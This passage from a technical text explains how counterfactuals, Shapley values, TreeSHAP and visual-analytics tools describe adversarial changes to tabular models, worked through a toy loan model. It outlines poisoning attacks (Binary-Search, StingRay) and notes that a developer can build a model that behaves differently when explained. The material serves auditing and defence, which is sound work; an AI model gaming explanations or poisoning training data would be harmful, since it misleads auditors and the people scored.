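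This objection is only partly convincing. Any model with a cut-off will sometimes refuse one of two nearly identical applicants. But if the score changed smoothly, the refused applicant would score just above the cut-off, and the lender could truthfully say they were nearly accepted. The score of 1.5 doesn't show that this applicant was nearly accepted.

The map is valid only for the fixed values of the other columns. At Q = 3, the two left-hand boxes in the bottom row both score −0.1, so lowering utilisation is enough by itself. Plotting an altered record on the wrong map can show the wrong decision. For example, the record (60, 11, 3) gets the loan, but on the map for Q = 4 it lands in a box marked "refuse". When three or more columns have changed, no two-column map contains both the original and the altered record. A table with 48 columns has 1,128 possible two-column maps, so it makes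 sense to draw only those for columns that changed.

### Tools for trying out changes

The What-If Tool combines several of these displays. A user can edit a value in a record and see the new score without writing code. The tool can also find the record's nearest counterfactual, which Wexler and colleagues define as the most similar row in the loaded data that received a different decision. It shows the two rows side by side and highlights the differences.

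The tool picks its counterfactuals from the rows that the user loads, so *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) is wrong to describe it as needing no dataset. As of May 2025, the open-source software index Ecosyste.ms listed the latest change to the tool's code as being from September 2024.

Real rows contain values that somebody actually had, but the nearest one can be far away. If the closest successful applicant in the lender's files is (55, 20, 3), the L1 distance is 1.2 standard deviations, almost nine times the 0.14 for (60, 12, 4). The tool is therefore good for finding a similar person who got a loan, but it overstates how much someone must change to get one.

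A surprising counterfactual may need a second display to explain it. In the census data, a neural network rated one person with capital gains of 3,411 as a low earner, and the nearest person it rated as a high earner had gains of 0. Yet increasing the first person's gains to 20,000 raised the score for high income from 0.336 to 0.991. The one-column curve explained both results by showing that the network had learned that small gains suggest a low income, large gains suggest a high one, and zero gains are compatible with either.

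The tool's distance measure divides the difference between two numbers by the standard deviation. For two different categories, it uses the probability that two random rows share a value in that column. Changing a value in a column with many categories therefore adds oddly little to the distance. If 500 police officers each made the same number of stops, swapping one officer for another would add 0.002. Swapping male for female would add 0.5 if the sexes were equally common.

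In one case study, students at MIT trained a linear model on records of police stops in Boston to predict whether officers would search or frisk the person. Apart from date and time, the nearest counterfactual often differed from the original record only in the officer's ID, and the students concluded that the officer was the most important input. These pairs show that changing the officer can reverse the prediction. However, if the tool treated the IDs as categories, it would have favoured such pairs whatever the model had learned, so they would be poor evidence that the officer mattered most.

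Cheng, Ming and Qu (2020), in *DECE*, generate new records instead. Their program looks for several counterfactuals at once by minimising

L = L_valid + λ₁ L_dist + λ₂ L_div.

L_valid is zero once every record has the desired decision, L_dist adds up the records' distances from the original, and L_div falls as the records become more different from one another. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance among the three terms. The program then repeats the search using only the columns that changed most, rounds the values, and repairs any record that rounding has pushed back across the decision boundary.

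DECE displays the results on parallel axes, one for each column, and draws each record as a line joining its values. Users can lock a column or limit its range and search again. Cheng and colleagues demonstrate this on a neural network trained on German credit data, using the record of a man whom the model rates as a good risk. Every counterfactual gives him a lower-ranked job or changes his sex to female. Once the user locks the job column, every remaining counterfactual changes his sex. A tool that showed only one counterfactual might have shown the job change and missed the possible discrimination.

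For the loan applicant, parallel axes could show the nearest record in each of the six boxes where the lender grants the loan. All six records have a utilisation of 60 or less, and each also has at least 12 months in the job or at most 3 enquiries. These records would have to come from another search, because the DECE prototype needs a gradient and so can't handle tree ensembles.

DECE's distance depends on the units of numeric columns unless the analyst rescales them first. It divides the change in each numeric column by the column's range and by 1 + MAD, where MAD is the median absolute deviation, or the typical distance from the median. The range cancels the units, but 1 + MAD does not. If the MAD of utilisation is 15 percentage points, 1 + MAD is 16 when the table stores percentages and 1.15 when it stores fractions, so the same change adds about 14 times as much to the distance when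 the table stores fractions.

### The tests that switched

Anyone who has the trees can list the tests that gave different results for the two records. For (60, 12, 4), the list is short:

| Tree | Applicant's path | Altered record's path | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | U above 60 | U 60 or less | −1.0 |
| 2 | M under 12 | M 12 or more | −0.8 |
| 3 | Q above 3, then U above 50 | The same | 0 |

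This shows a developer which parts of the model to examine. For an ensemble of 200 trees, the explanation works best if it shows only the trees whose output changed and sums the changes by column and threshold. Many trees may test utilisation near 60 per cent, and some may push the score the other way.

The list is less clear when a tree tests more than one column. For example, the altered record (50, 11, 3) also gets the loan, with a score of −0.1. In Tree 3, it leaves the applicant's path at the test on Q and never reaches the test on U. The list therefore shows a change of −0.6 due to Q, although U also fell past its threshold in that tree. A tree that tested U first could give every applicant the same score as Tree 3 does, yet its list would show the paths splitting at U. The credit each column gets shouldn't depend on the order of the tests.

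### Dividing the change among the columns

The Shapley value solves this problem by considering every order. It comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who earned it together. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, describe it as a procedure: add the players one at a time in random order, credit each with the difference it makes on joining, and average over all orders. In a model, the players are the columns and the payoff is the score. For column i, the formula is

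φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ],

where n is the number of columns and the sum covers every set S of columns that excludes i. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the columns in S come before i. The value v(S) is the score when only the columns in S are present.

A model can't score a record with columns missing, so the missing values need replacements. Sundararajan and Najmi propose Baseline Shapley, which takes the replacements from one reference record. Nair and colleagues apply this method to credit refusals. US lenders must give applicants the reasons for a refusal or tell them that they can ask for the reasons.

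We can explain an alteration by taking the original record as the reference and switching its columns to the altered values one by one. For (60, 12, 4), switching U first lowers the score from 1.5 to 0.5, and then switching M lowers it to −0.3. Switching M first lowers the score from 1.5 to 0.7, and then switching U lowers it to −0.3. U contributes −1.0 and M contributes −0.8 in both orders because no tree uses both columns.

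For (50, 11, 3), the order matters:

| Order | Score | U contributes | Q contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| U, then Q | 1.5 → 0.1 → −0.1 | −1.4 | −0.2 |
| Q, then U | 1.5 → 0.9 → −0.1 | −1.0 | −0.6 |
| **Average** | | **−1.2** | **−0.4** |

Tree 3 adds its 0.4 only when enquiries are above 3 and utilisation is above 50. Whichever column changes first removes that 0.4, so averaging over the orders splits the credit equally. The list of switched tests followed only the order in which Q changes first.

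A column that didn't change always contributes zero, so the analyst can leave it out of the calculation. If an attack on the 48-column phishing model changed five columns, an exact answer would take 2⁵ = 32 scores, compared with about 280 trillion for all 48. Nair and colleagues consider up to about 20 columns manageable.

The calculation relies on mixtures of the two records, such as (50, 11, 4). When columns are closely related, as utilisation and card balance are, some mixtures may be impossible, and the model may never have learned to score them sensibly.

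Nair and colleagues treat related columns as one. In their simulated credit-card data, three measures of late payment separately account for 31, 17 and 29 per cent of one refusal. As a group, they account for 76 per cent, which is easier to explain to the applicant. Rankings of individual related columns can also be unstable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports that the column with the highest SHAP value changed with randomness in training in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets.

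### Choosing the record to compare with

The obvious reference for explaining an adversarial record is the original record, but a lender explaining an ordinary refusal has to choose a reference. Nair and colleagues discuss using an applicant with excellent values in every column, an applicant at a chosen percentile of each column, or the nearest point at which the refused applicant would be accepted. Their method works with any of these, but the choice can change which reason seems most important.

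In their example, the lender refuses anyone whose predicted probability of default is above 0.25. One refused applicant has a predicted probability of 0.294, compared with 0.016 for the reference, which takes the 75th percentile value in each column. The length of the applicant's credit history accounts for 59.5 per cent of the difference, and credit enquiries in the past year account for 31.2 per cent.

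These shares describe a gap of 3.24 in log-odds, the scale on which the model adds up the columns' contributions. But the applicant is only 0.22 above the cut-off. The column for recent enquiries alone contributes 1.01, so fewer enquiries might well have been enough for approval. The explanation shows how the applicant differs from a very safe customer, which is of little use to someone who narrowly missed approval.

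Albini, Long and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*, instead compare the applicant with a set of counterfactuals, such as the 100 nearest neighbours with the desired decision, and average the results. A Shapley value doesn't show whether to raise or lower a column's value, so they also add an arrow for each column, pointing from the applicant's value towards the average of the set.

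When the counterfactuals are (60, 12, 4) and (60, 11, 3), the applicant's attributions are 1.0 for U, 0.4 for M and 0.3 for Q, and the arrows point down, up and down. The applicant needs to lower U and change either M or Q, but a reader could easily conclude that all three columns must change. With only two or three counterfactuals, showing each one separately is clearer.

### Comparing a score with a population

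SHAP values usually explain why a record got its score, compared with records in general. To calculate them, the analyst chooses a background population and fills each column treated as missing with values from that population's records. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proves that the resulting SHAP values are the average of the Baseline Shapley values calculated against each background record.

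*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) recommends using the average score as the starting point because a single reference record can be arbitrary. This is a good reason when explaining one score, but a weaker one when explaining what an alteration did, because that question already involves the original record.

To keep the arithmetic short, let the background be one successful applicant, (40, 24, 2), with a score of −0.9:

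| Record | Score | U | M | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (62, 11, 4), the applicant | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| (60, 12, 4) | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| (50, 11, 4) | 0.1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Each row adds up to the difference between that record's score and −0.9. Adding a second background record, (55, 30, 5), changes the applicant's attributions to 1.1 for U, 0.8 for M and 0.2 for Q. The attribution for enquiries halves because four enquiries are no worse than five in this model. Because the attributions can change when the applicant and the model do not, a report of SHAP values should state which background records were used.

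Another way to fill the gaps is to average only over records that match the applicant on the columns already present. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) shows that this divides credit among correlated columns, including columns the model never reads. Sundararajan and Najmi tested a linear model that used only three of ten measurements from diabetes patients, and the other seven still received attributions. An auditor checking whether a model uses a forbidden column could therefore wrongly conclude that it does.

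### How TreeSHAP works

Computing the formula directly requires evaluating all 2ⁿ subsets of the n columns, which is infeasible for wide tables. TreeSHAP, by Lundberg and colleagues, avoids this for tree ensembles. It can treat each tree separately because a column's Shapley value for a sum of trees is the total of its values for the individual trees.

When a test uses a missing column, the method follows both branches and weights each by the share of training records that took it. Suppose the lender trained Tree 3 on 100 applicants. Fifty had at most 3 enquiries, and the other 50 were divided equally between the two leaves for utilisation. For the applicant, the tree's expected output is then:

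- 0 if both columns are missing (0.5 × −0.2 + 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0)
- 0.1 if only U is present
- 0.2 if only Q is present
- 0.4 if both are present

U adds 0.1 when it comes first and 0.2 when it comes second, so its attribution is the average, 0.15. Q adds 0.2 when it comes first and 0.3 when it comes second, so its attribution is 0.25.

An older method, by Saabas, follows the applicant's path down the tree once and credits each test with the resulting change in expected output, which gives each column 0.2. This again considers the columns in only one order. Lundberg and colleagues show that the method can lower a column's attribution when the model changes to rely on that column more.

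TreeSHAP computes the average over all orders in one pass through each tree. As it descends, it tracks the proportion of subsets of each size that would reach each leaf. For n columns and T trees of at most L leaves and D levels, the running time grows with T × L × D², compared with T × L × 2ⁿ for direct evaluation. Lundberg and colleagues report that TreeSHAP took 0.08 seconds to explain an XGBoost model with 100 columns and 1,000 trees, each 10 levels deep.

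These weights come from the training records at each branch, so the results generally differ from attributions against a chosen background. Albini and colleagues use another exact algorithm for trees that accepts a background set. Two reports may therefore give different "SHAP values" for the same record and model.

### When an unchanged column's attribution moves

Suppose the applicant lowers utilisation to 50 and changes nothing else, so there are still four enquiries. The lender still refuses, at 0.1, but the attribution of Q against the background record (40, 24, 2) falls from 0.4 to 0.2.

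The calculation is correct. Lundberg and colleagues' SHAP interaction values explain the drop by separating what a column does alone from what it does jointly with another:

| | U = 62 | U = 50 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| U alone | 1.0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| M alone | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Q alone | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| U and Q jointly | 0.4 | 0 | −0.4 |
| **Total** | **2.4** | **1.0** | **−1.4** |

SHAP splits the joint effect equally between the two columns. When utilisation falls to 50, the joint effect disappears, so Q's SHAP value no longer includes its half.

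Subtracting the attributions of the two records therefore gives −1.2 for U and −0.2 for Q, as if a change in enquiries had helped. Baseline Shapley, with the original record as the reference, gives −1.4 for U and 0 for Q, which is correct because only utilisation changed. An analyst using the subtraction who took a shifted attribution as a sign of tampering would look for a false number of enquiries. The two methods agree for (60, 12, 4) and (50, 11, 3), so trying them on a couple of examples may not reveal the difference.

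Attributions also cannot replace the search. An attribution of 1.2 for utilisation does not show that the threshold is only two points away. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves that SHAP and similar methods have this limitation in general when the class of possible models is rich enough. A column can have the same attribution in two models even though increasing it slightly raises one model's score and lowers the other's.

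### Reading waterfall and force plots

A waterfall plot starts at a reference score and adds one bar per column, each beginning where the last one ended. A force plot puts the same bars along a single line, with those that raise the score on one side and those that lower it on the other, meeting at the final score. Both can show either kind of comparison:

| Question | Start | Bars | End |
|---|---|---|---|
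| Why did the applicant score 1.5? | −0.9 | Q +0.4, M +0.8, U +1.2 | 1.5 |
| Why did (60, 12, 4) score −0.3? | −0.9 | U +0.2, Q +0.4 | −0.3 |
| What moved the score to that of (60, 12, 4)? | 1.5 | U −1.0, M −0.8 | −0.3 |
| What moved the score to that of (50, 11, 3)? | 1.5 | U −1.2, Q −0.4 | −0.1 |

The starting point needs a clear label. In the plot for (60, 12, 4) against the background, both bars point towards refusal, although this record gets the loan. The bars show only that the record scores worse than (40, 24, 2), which was further below the cut-off.

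The running totals between the bars are also easy to misread. Each bar is an average over different orders of changing the features, so the totals don't represent steps that anyone could take. In the plot for (50, 11, 3), the total after the first bar is 1.5 − 1.2 = 0.3, but an applicant who only lowered utilisation to 50 would score 0.1, and no record in this model scores 0.3.

The bar that crosses zero is also not necessarily the decisive one. For (60, 12, 4), the applicant needed the changes to both M and U, but only the bar drawn later of the two crosses zero.

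*Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* (2020) objects more broadly to such plots. It discusses one that breaks a mortality score of 4 into 2.5 + 0.5 + 3 − 2, and argues that the viewer still doesn't know where these numbers come from or why adding them makes sense in medicine. The list of switched tests can partly answer this. Next to the bar of −1.0 for utilisation, it would show that the whole amount comes from one test at 60 per cent. The lender could then check whether borrowers just above 60 per cent default more often than those just below it.

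## Charting weaknesses across a dataset and inside the trees

A single adversarial record proves that a model has a weak spot. To find out how many applicants it affects, an auditor attacks every record in a test set and saves one row for each. Each row holds the original and altered values, the model's decision on each version, the true outcome if known, and the distance between the two versions. This table contains all the data needed for the usual charts.

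The loan model's three trees amount to one rule, so we can do an exact search by hand for ten applicants. The lender refuses anyone with utilisation above 60 per cent, and anyone with both under 12 months in the job and more than 3 enquiries. Distances are L-infinity, measured in standard deviations, and every feature value must be a whole number. We assume that all ten decisions are right.

| Applicant | Age | (U, M, Q) | Decision | Nearest reversal | Distance |
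|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 or over | (20, 90, 1) | grant | U to 61 | 2.05 |
| 2 | 25 or over | (30, 80, 2) | grant | U to 61 | 1.55 |
| 3 | 25 or over | (35, 72, 0) | grant | U to 61 | 1.30 |
| 4 | 25 or over | (40, 60, 2) | grant | U to 61 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 25 or over | (45, 66, 3) | grant | U to 61 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 25 or over | (49, 70, 1) | grant | U to 61 | 0.60 |
| 7 | 25 or over | (80, 50, 5) | refuse | U to 60 | 1.00 |
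| 8 | 25 or over | (90, 65, 2) | refuse | U to 60 | 1.50 |
| 9 | under 25 | (62, 11, 4) | refuse | U to 60, M to 12 | **0.10** |
| 10 | under 25 | (55, 9, 4) | refuse | M to 12 | **0.125** |

### Accuracy against budget

The most common chart puts the attack budget on the horizontal axis and the share of records that the model still labels correctly on the vertical axis. The horizontal axis needs a distance measure and a unit, and the vertical axis needs a denominator. Suppose a model labels 90 of 100 records correctly and an attack makes it mislabel 45 of those 90. Accuracy under attack is 45 per cent of all 100 records, but the attack's success rate is 50 per cent of the 90 records that the model originally got right. The chart therefore needs a label showing which figure it plots.

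A flat curve may only reflect a useless attack, like the nearly flat one that Rajhans and Khawarev obtained for ZOO against XGBoost.

The loan model doesn't read age, but the lender knows it and can split the results:

| Budget | All ten | 25 or over (8) | Under 25 (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 100% | 50% |
| 0.3 | **80%** | **100%** | **0%** |
| 0.6 | 70% | 88% | 0% |
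| 1.0 | 50% | 63% | 0% |
| Average smallest change | 1.01 | 1.23 | 0.11 |

At a budget of 0.3, the model still classifies 80 per cent of applicants correctly, and the smallest change that reverses a decision averages one standard deviation. Neither figure shows that every applicant under 25 can reverse the decision with a tiny change. The Robustness Index up to 0.3 is 0.875 for all ten applicants and 0.375 for those under 25. Younger people tend to have spent less time in a job, so the threshold at 12 months affects them more, even though the model does not use age.

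Two people are far too few to judge a real group. Rajhans and Khawarev ran HopSkipJump on 120 records per model, and even that many leaves a margin of error of about 9 percentage points when accuracy is near 50 per cent. For a subgroup of 12 records, the margin would be about 28 points. An auditor should therefore attack a fixed number of records from each subgroup instead of sampling in proportion to its size. An auditor who checks dozens of subgroups will also find some that look fragile by chance, and should repeat the attack on fresh records before reporting those subgroups.

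### The smallest change for each record

A histogram of the smallest reversing changes holds the same information as the accuracy curve if the search finds the true minimums. The curve's height at any budget is the share of records that the model gets right and whose smallest change exceeds that budget. But the histogram makes separate groups easier to see. For the ten applicants, it shows two records near 0.1, none between 0.125 and 0.6, and the rest spread up to 2.05.

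Records with no known reversal need their own bar. If the search stops at 1.0, it finds reversals for only five of the ten applicants, and their average distance is 0.53. Dropping the other five would make the model look about half as robust as it is. If the search is not exact, the auditor can add a second curve, based on certificates, as the lower bound on accuracy.

Counting changed columns can give the opposite ranking. *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* (2026) defines the robustness of a decision as the smallest number of columns that must change to reverse it. The method computes this from necessary reasons, which are minimal statements about a record whose violation, in the right way, reverses the decision. Applicant 9 has two:

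- U is above 60, or M is under 12.
- U is above 60, or Q is above 3.

To make the first statement false, both U and M must change, and to make the second false, both U and Q must. Either way, two columns must change, so the robustness of this refusal is 2. For each of the other nine applicants, changing one column is enough to reverse the decision. The applicant closest to a reversed decision by distance is therefore the most robust of the ten by column count.

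### Which columns the attack changes

A bar chart of how often each column changes should divide each count by the number of reversed records, since failed attacks provide little information about which changes work. The bars can add up to more than 100 per cent because one reversal may change several columns. Across all ten applicants, U changes in nine reversals and M in two. With a budget of 0.3, the attack reverses the decisions for only the two youngest applicants, changing M for both and U for one. An auditor who charted only the results for all ten applicants would probably start with the wrong threshold.

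The chart should mark columns that the rules protect, or readers will take a bar of zero to mean that the model is robust to changes in them. Ties are also a problem, because a search that minimises the number of changed columns may return any of the tied answers. Applicant 10, for example, can get the loan by changing either M or Q. *Circuit Representations* gives an algorithm that lists all the reversals with the fewest changed columns, so an analyst could separate the columns changed in every such reversal from those that have substitutes.

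### Flows between decisions

A table of decisions before and after the attack shows the direction of the changes. At a budget of 0.3, the loan model gives:

| Before the attack | After: grant | After: refuse | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant (6) | 6 | 0 | 0% |
| Refuse (4) | 2 | 2 | **50%** |

The attack reverses 20 per cent of all decisions but 50 per cent of refusals. Applicants only have a reason to reverse refusals, so the lender should calculate the attack's success rate as a share of those. The difference is larger for rare events. If one payment in 100 is fraudulent, an attack that gets every fraudulent payment past a detector that normally catches them all changes only 1 per cent of the detector's decisions.

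AURORA, a 2026 tool for tabular data from Silva and colleagues, produces both this kind of matrix and the category charts that expose invalid records. It uses the decisions on clean records as the reference, so it doesn't need true outcomes, but the matrix can't show whether a new decision is right. AURORA also records how long each attack takes and reports a standard score and a worst-case score. The standard score combines all the attacks, so adding weak ones can make a model look safer.

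AURORA's adjustment for distance can bring back the problem with averages. The reported figures fit applying one distance to a whole attack. If that distance is a mean, a few extreme records can outweigh many realistic ones. Suppose the tolerance is 4 and an attack reverses 100 decisions, 90 at a distance of 2 and 10 at 100. The mean distance is 11.8, which reduces the success rate from 100 to about 3 per cent, although 90 of the reversals were within the tolerance. Weighting each record separately would keep the rate above 90 per cent.

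### Why a map of the records misleads

Another option is a scatterplot with one dot per record, but a table with 48 columns must first be projected onto two dimensions. t-SNE, a widely used projection method, turns the distances between records into probabilities that they are neighbours, then moves the dots until distances on the page give similar probabilities. UMAP, a newer method, also tries to keep neighbours together. When the dots are coloured by decision, the colours often form separate regions, and a reader may take the distance from a dot to the other colour as a measure of robustness.

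That reading fails even for the loan model. Four records in three columns can all be equally far from one another, like the corners of a pyramid with triangular faces, but four points on a page can't. A flat map of such records has to distort some distances, and the problem gets worse with more columns. t-SNE also adjusts its scale to how crowded the records are in each area, so the same gap on the page can stand for different distances.

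Even a perfect map of the records would not show the model's thresholds. Suppose 50 refused applicants all resemble (62, 11, 4), and the nearest successful one is (40, 24, 2). The map shows a tight cluster of refusals with a wide gap around it, because the dataset lacks applicants with values in between. But the decision boundary runs close to the cluster, and each of the 50 applicants is about two points and one month from a loan.

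Which records appear close together also depends on what is projected. *Explaining Vulnerabilities to Adversarial Machine Learning through Visual Analytics* (Ma, Xie and colleagues, 2019) projects the values in the columns, which would put the applicant and (60, 12, 4) almost on top of each other. BOOSTVis, from *Visual Diagnosis of Tree Boosting Methods* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2018), projects the model's scores, so the same two records would be far apart, with scores of 1.5 and −0.3. DeforestVis (Chatzimparmpas, Martins and colleagues, 2023) projects the branch that each record takes in a set of one-test trees. Records that take the same branch in every tree have identical inputs to the projection, whether they are 1 point or 40 points from the next threshold.

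Projections are still useful for finding groups of similar records. Colouring each dot by the size of the smallest change that reverses the model's prediction, computed in the original columns, would mean readers don't have to guess a record's robustness from its position.

### Views built for poisoned training data

Ma and colleagues designed their system for poisoning attacks that add training records to make the retrained model mislabel a chosen target. The system includes two attacks. The Binary-Search Attack finds the target's nearest neighbour with the desired label and inserts a record halfway between them. If the model doesn't give that midpoint the desired label, the attack tries a point closer to the neighbour. StingRay copies a neighbour with the desired label and randomly changes its less informative columns. Both attacks retrain the model and repeat until the target's label flips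 or the budget runs out.

The user starts from a table of training records that lists each one's estimated distance to the decision boundary and the smallest number of insertions needed to flip it. Red marks targets that need insertions amounting to less than 5 per cent of the training data, yellow marks 5 to 20 per cent, and green marks more. Choosing a target opens four views. Their design partly carries over to altered inputs:

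| View | Use for poisoning | Possible use for altered inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Models | A radar chart compares the original and retrained models on eight measures, including missed positives and recall | Compare one model's results on original and altered records |
| Records | A t-SNE plot, and a row per record with an arrow from its old to its new distance from the boundary | Draw the arrow from the original record to the altered one |
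| Columns | Histograms for both classes and the inserted records, with each column's importance before and after | Compare original and altered values; the importance ranking stays the same |
| Local neighbourhoods | A graph linking the target, inserted records and other flipped records to their neighbours | None, because altering an input doesn't retrain the model |

The links in the neighbourhood graph show how much one training record affects another's prediction. The program removes the first record, retrains the model and measures how far the second record's predicted probability moves. The graph also shows untargeted records whose predictions flipped as a side effect of the attack. By contrast, altering a loan application doesn't change the decision for anyone else.

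The arrows between boundary distances are the most useful part for altered records, but they need more accurate distances. Ma and colleagues step away from a record in random directions until the label flips, then keep the shortest distance found. With many columns, few random directions point towards the boundary. For a linear model with 784 columns, even the best of 1,000 directions would typically give a distance eight to nine times too long. Both case studies use logistic regression, for which a formula gives the exact distance.

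The first case study uses 400 images of handwritten 6s and 8s. The user picks the image that takes the most insertions to flip, and StingRay flips it by inserting only 14 images, or 3.5 per cent of the dataset. The radar chart hardly changes and no other image flips, so someone who monitored only overall accuracy would miss the attack. The t-SNE plot shows the inserted images reaching from one cluster into the other. After the attack, the target lies just across the boundary, and further changes to the data could flip it back.

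The second study attacks a spam filter trained on 400 emails with 57 columns of word frequencies and similar measures. Inserting 51 emails to flip one target reduces the filter's recall, the share of spam it catches, from 0.90 to 0.81, and missed spam rises from 16 emails to 30. Flipping another target takes only 29 insertions and lowers recall by nearly as much, 0.07.

Ma and colleagues attribute the lower recall to more than 20 other emails that switched from spam to non-spam. But the filter missed only 14 more spam emails than before, so at least seven of the changed labels must have corrected earlier mistakes. The corrected emails could be normal ones that the filter had wrongly flagged or spam that it had missed.

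The system is also hard to scale. Computing the number of insertions took about 15 minutes for 400 records, the dots start to overlap above about 1,000 records, and the neighbourhood graph handles up to 100. Ma and colleagues leave attacks on altered inputs to future work.

### Following altered inputs through a tree

Jin and Chen (2024), in *TA3*, do deal with altered inputs, though theirs are images. Their program uses the One Pixel attack, which searches for a pixel whose change makes a classifier fail, and tests single decision trees. The screen has four views:

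- The Dataset View loads the data and lets the user choose which images to attack.
- The Attack Generation View sets up the attack and shows the altered images one at a time, as an animation or in a grid.
- The Model View draws the tree and the images flowing through it.
- The Results View has a scatterplot of two columns, a matrix of predictions, and parallel axes for all the columns.

The user can limit which pixels and colours the attack may use. They can also set the target label, the number of pixels changed per attack, the number of altered images, and the search's population size and number of rounds. The user then chooses which original and altered images to send through the tree, and can see where attacks divert correctly labelled images onto wrong paths.

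The trees take 15 principal components of each image as input, not its pixels. Each component is a weighted sum of the pixel values, so changing one pixel can shift all 15 columns at once. In a loan application, changing M affects only the tests on M and on columns computed from it. The flow display also works for tables, but the patterns found with One Pixel attacks may not hold there.

An ensemble needs a count of diverted records for each test, since nobody can follow flows through hundreds of trees by eye. At a budget of 0.3, the attack reverses the decisions for two of the ten loan applicants. The test at 12 months diverts both, the test at 60 per cent utilisation diverts one, and the tests in Tree 3 divert neither. Dividing each count by the number of records that reach the test would keep tests near the top of large trees from dominating the chart.

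Jin and Chen also define six measures from the true label, the prediction before the attack and the prediction after it. Suppose a lender attacks 100 past applications whose outcomes it knows:

| | Right, stays right | Right, then wrong | Wrong, then right | Wrong, stays wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 who defaulted | 30 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| 50 who repaid | 36 | 4 | 6 | 4 |

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
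|---|---|---|
| Model-robustness rate | Unchanged decisions ÷ all records | 76% |
| Attack-breach rate | Changed decisions ÷ all records | 24% |
| Adversarial-impact rate | Right, then wrong ÷ all records | 14% |
| Attack-failure rate | 100% minus the adversarial-impact rate | 86% |
| Intended-perturbation rate | Right, then wrong ÷ changed decisions | 58% |
| Unintended-perturbation rate | Wrong, then right ÷ changed decisions | 42% |

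Although 24 decisions changed, accuracy falls only from 80 to 76 per cent because 10 of the changes corrected mistakes. Jin and Chen also calculate the measures separately for each true label. In this example, the adversarial-impact rate is 20 per cent for people who defaulted and 8 per cent for people who repaid.

The adversarial-impact rate divides by all decisions, including those the model already got wrong. An attack can only spoil a correct decision, so a model that is right half the time can never score above 50 per cent, however fragile it is. Dividing by the 80 correct decisions instead gives 17.5 per cent here and makes models of different accuracy easier to compare.

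When an attacker tries each record more than once, the success rate also needs a breakdown by record. If the attacker makes ten attempts on each of 100 records and succeeds 100 times, it may have succeeded every time on ten records or once on every record. Jin and Chen report the numbers of records and attempts with each rate, but those numbers are the same in both cases.

One experiment used trees with depths of 2, 4, 6 and 8 on three image datasets. On two of the datasets, more accurate trees had higher attack-breach rates. This may partly reflect the rate's denominator, since a more accurate model has more correct predictions that an attack can change. Another experiment varied how many columns training could consider at each split, and the more accurate trees were more robust. Accuracy was therefore a poor predictor of robustness in these experiments.

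A chart from that second test is also labelled inconsistently, as the breach rate in its caption and the failure rate in the text. According to the text, two models swap places compared with the robustness chart. The breach rate is 100 per cent minus the robustness rate, so the order of the models must be exactly reversed, and the caption must be wrong if the swap is real.

### Making hundreds of trees readable

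Liu and colleagues built BOOSTVis to diagnose the training of XGBoost and LightGBM, another boosting program. It groups similar trees and draws one representative of each group. In one example, it reduces the 800 trees for a single product category to five groups. Alongside the groups, it charts tree size and the model's errors for each class as training adds trees. It also ranks the columns that best separate a chosen set of records. When the user opens a tree, the width of each branch shows how many records pass through it.

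Width is a poor measure of importance when studying attacks. In tree 551 of one model, most products ended in a leaf that changed their score by only −0.00015, while other leaves changed it by more than 0.01. An attack that diverted thousands of records into or out of that first leaf might change no decisions. Multiplying the number of diverted records by the average change in score would give a more useful width.

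The grouping also omits the columns and thresholds an attacker needs. BOOSTVis compares trees by their shape and by the mix of classes at each test, so two trees in one group can test different columns at different thresholds. Liu and colleagues ran two case studies on data covering 206,246 products with 93 columns. They aimed to understand and improve training, and neither study attacked the model. Using BOOSTVis, experts reduced a model's prediction error to slightly below that of the best single boosting model in the original competition.

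DeforestVis replaces the model with a simpler surrogate, a sequence of stumps (trees with a single test) trained to reproduce the original model's predictions. A chart shows how fidelity, the share of training records on which the two models agree, rises as stumps are added. On breast-cancer data with nine columns, three stumps matched more than 97 per cent of the original predictions and 11 matched all of them. A model for diabetes needed more stumps, with eight matching just over 90 per cent of its predictions and a much larger set matching about 96 per cent.

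A sum of stumps can't represent every combination of columns. It can reproduce the loan decisions exactly, for example by giving 2 points for utilisation above 60 per cent, 1 for under 12 months and 1 for more than 3 enquiries, and refusing anyone above 1.5. But it can't reproduce a fraud model that flags a payment when either the card or the customer's phone is abroad, but not both. No set of points can lift the total above the cut-off for each sign alone and still leave it at or below the cut-off for the two together.

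High fidelity can also conceal errors where attacks happen. Suppose a surrogate for the loan model puts the utilisation threshold at 65 instead of 60. If only 3 per cent of applicants fall between those values, fidelity is at least 97 per cent. For the applicant at (62, 11, 4), a search on the surrogate suggests that one more month in the job is enough, but the real model still refuses (62, 12, 4). For someone accepted at (60, 30, 2), the surrogate puts the boundary six points away when it is actually one point away.

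Users of DeforestVis can round thresholds to make them easier to read. The fidelity chart shows how rounding affects agreement, but not how it affects distances. If utilisation runs from 0 to 1, rounding to one decimal place can move a threshold by up to 5 percentage points. In the loan example, that is 0.25 standard deviations, more than twice the smallest change that would reverse the decision for the applicant.

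Chatzimparmpas and colleagues demonstrate the tool on health data but don't test it against adversarial attacks. Its what-if feature shows which records change branches when the user moves a threshold in the model, whereas an attacker would change the record. They estimate that the tool can handle several thousand records and several tens of columns. An auditor could use the stumps to choose which thresholds to examine first, but should still run the attack on the original model.

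## Checking whether the attributions can be trusted

SHAP values can mislead even when they are calculated correctly. An attack on a record can change its attributions as well as the model's decision. A developer can build a model that behaves differently when someone tries to explain it. An analyst can try many models or background records and report whichever gives the most convenient explanation. A check that catches one of these problems can miss the others.

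### Attributions that shift under attack

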